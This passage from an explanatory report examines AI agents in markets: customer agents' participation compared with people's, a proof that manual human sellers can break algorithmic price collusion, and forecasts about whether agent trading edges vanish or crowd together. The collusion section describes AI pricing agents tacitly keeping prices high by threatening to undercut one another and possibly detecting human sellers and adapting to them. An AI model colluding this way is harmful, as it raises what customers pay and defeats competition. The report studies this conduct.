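Over 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most customers joined. The table compares these agents with people in an earlier experiment, for markets where customers couldn't recognise a seller from one round to the next or check which repair they got.

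| | People | Agents without a set goal | Agents told to maximise their own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers taking part | 73% | 77% | 67% |
| Customers per seller with any business | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Average price paid | 5.35 | 4.66 | 3.95 |
| Big problems given the cheap repair | 73% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Customer's average result per round | 1.21 | 1.61 | 2.50 |

Erlei and Meub describe participation as substantially higher among agents than among people. Agents without a set goal took part more than people in all four kinds of market studied, though sometimes by only a few percentage points. Agents told to maximise their own payoff took part less than people in two of the four. Trade was much more concentrated among agents in every case, because most customer agents went to the same cheap seller.

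Customer agents paid attention to prices but largely ignored the sellers' incentives to cheat. In one market where they could recognise sellers, they mostly kept coming back, even though they averaged 0.87 a round and could have had 1.6 by staying away. People averaged 0.94 in the same market. So an agent won't necessarily protect its owner by leaving, and the number of agents in a market is a poor sign of how well their owners are doing.

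### Breaking collusion by hand

People gain from automated market makers only if the makers compete. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without any explicit agreement, by punishing any program that cuts its price. Hadfield and Koh describe a similar outcome among simulated trading programs. After random losses, the programs all learned to avoid aggressive trading, so they kept more of the profit.

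Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) proved in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* that one person can undermine price collusion among AI agents. In their model, N sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing. In each round, they set prices between $0 and $1, and the lowest price wins all the customers. AI agents keep the price at $1 by threatening to cut it if anyone else does. One owner then takes over from their agent and sets prices by hand, using any simple strategy that in the long run earns about as much as the best fixed price would have.

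Suppose there are ten sellers.

1. The lowest-earning seller makes at most 10 cents a round while the agents collude.
2. The agents' threats must make it pointless to break ranks, so a person who takes over for that seller must also make no more than about 10 cents.
3. If the other sellers' lowest price were above 50 cents more than a fifth of the time, the person could charge 50 cents and make more than that. For the same reason, it can be above 20 cents at most half the time.
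4. Applying this limit at every price gives a highest possible average of (1 + ln N)/N dollars, or 33 cents.

The limit is 10 cents with 50 sellers, but still 85 cents with two. A similar limit applies if the person replaces any agent that earns no more than the median. If several people set prices by hand, the limit is 74 cents with two people, 41 with three and 9 with five, whichever sellers they replace.

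The result can fail even in a large market. The price can stay near $1 if the highest-earning seller switches, or if the agents detect that a person has taken over and change their strategy in response. More capable agents may well be able to do this. The model also assumes that every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Human sellers may also follow a high price instead of testing a lower one. Collina and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which prices rose as more sellers used AI.

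When the number of manual sellers falls from three to two, the highest possible price rises from 41 cents to 74. If this result carries over to trading, where a market maker's spread is its price, human makers may protect customers by staying in the market. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become agent-only as agents outcompete people on speed or cost. However, the strategies in the proof are simple enough for a program to follow, so an independent bot that undercuts the others could replace the people who leave.

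### Do edges vanish, or do agents crowd together?

One forecast is that cheap agents will eliminate the bots' advantage. This depends on the advantage coming mainly from skills anyone can now rent, such as reading company reports or comparing prices, and on most people using agents of similar quality. GPT-4's stock predictions became less valuable as more traders adopted such models, which supports the forecast. But the advantage can't disappear completely, because then nobody would pay to gather information. A $20 monthly fee for the agent would also take 4.8% a year from a $5,000 account.

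The other forecast is that similar agents will crowd into the same trades. It assumes that they run on the same few models, read the same public news and act at about the same time. Suppose good news raises a share's value from $10 to $10.20. A fast firm buys at $10.02. Thousands of agents then buy on the same news and push the price up to $10.25, where the firm sells to them and makes 23 cents a share. When the price settles at $10.20, the last agents to buy have lost 5 cents a share, even though they read the news correctly.

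Hadfield and Koh explain that agents' independent mistakes cancel out in a large market, but a shared bias can move prices. Robinhood's short menu of models makes shared mistakes plausible, though customers give their agents different instructions, which could make their trades less alike. The losses in Prediction Arena don't show whether the models made the same mistakes, because the bid-ask spread and fees would have hurt them even if their bets had nothing in common.

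The forecasts predict different things:

| What to measure | If edges vanish | If agents crowd together |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' orders after news | A mix of buying and selling | Mostly on one side, within minutes |
| Prices after agents trade | Stay where they are | Partly reverse |
| Profits of the fastest firms | Fall | Rise with the number of agents |
| Prices wholesalers give agents' orders | No worse than other customers' | Worse, because the orders are one-sided |

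Brokers and wholesalers have most of these data. They could also use outages as a test, because when one company's model stops working, its customers' agents stop trading while the others continue. Smaller price reversals during outages would suggest that the missing agents had been crowding into the same trades.

The two forecasts may each be right about a different kind of advantage. An agent that reads the news well can remove a professional's advantage in a market that moves over days, such as one on an election. In a five-minute bitcoin market, an agent that checks prices every 15 minutes would miss most of the trading. Batch auctions might help slow traders there. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, batching turned slow traders' average loss of 3.4 units into a gain of 9.2 when the other traders were simple programs, but it didn't protect them when the other traders were Claude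 agents.
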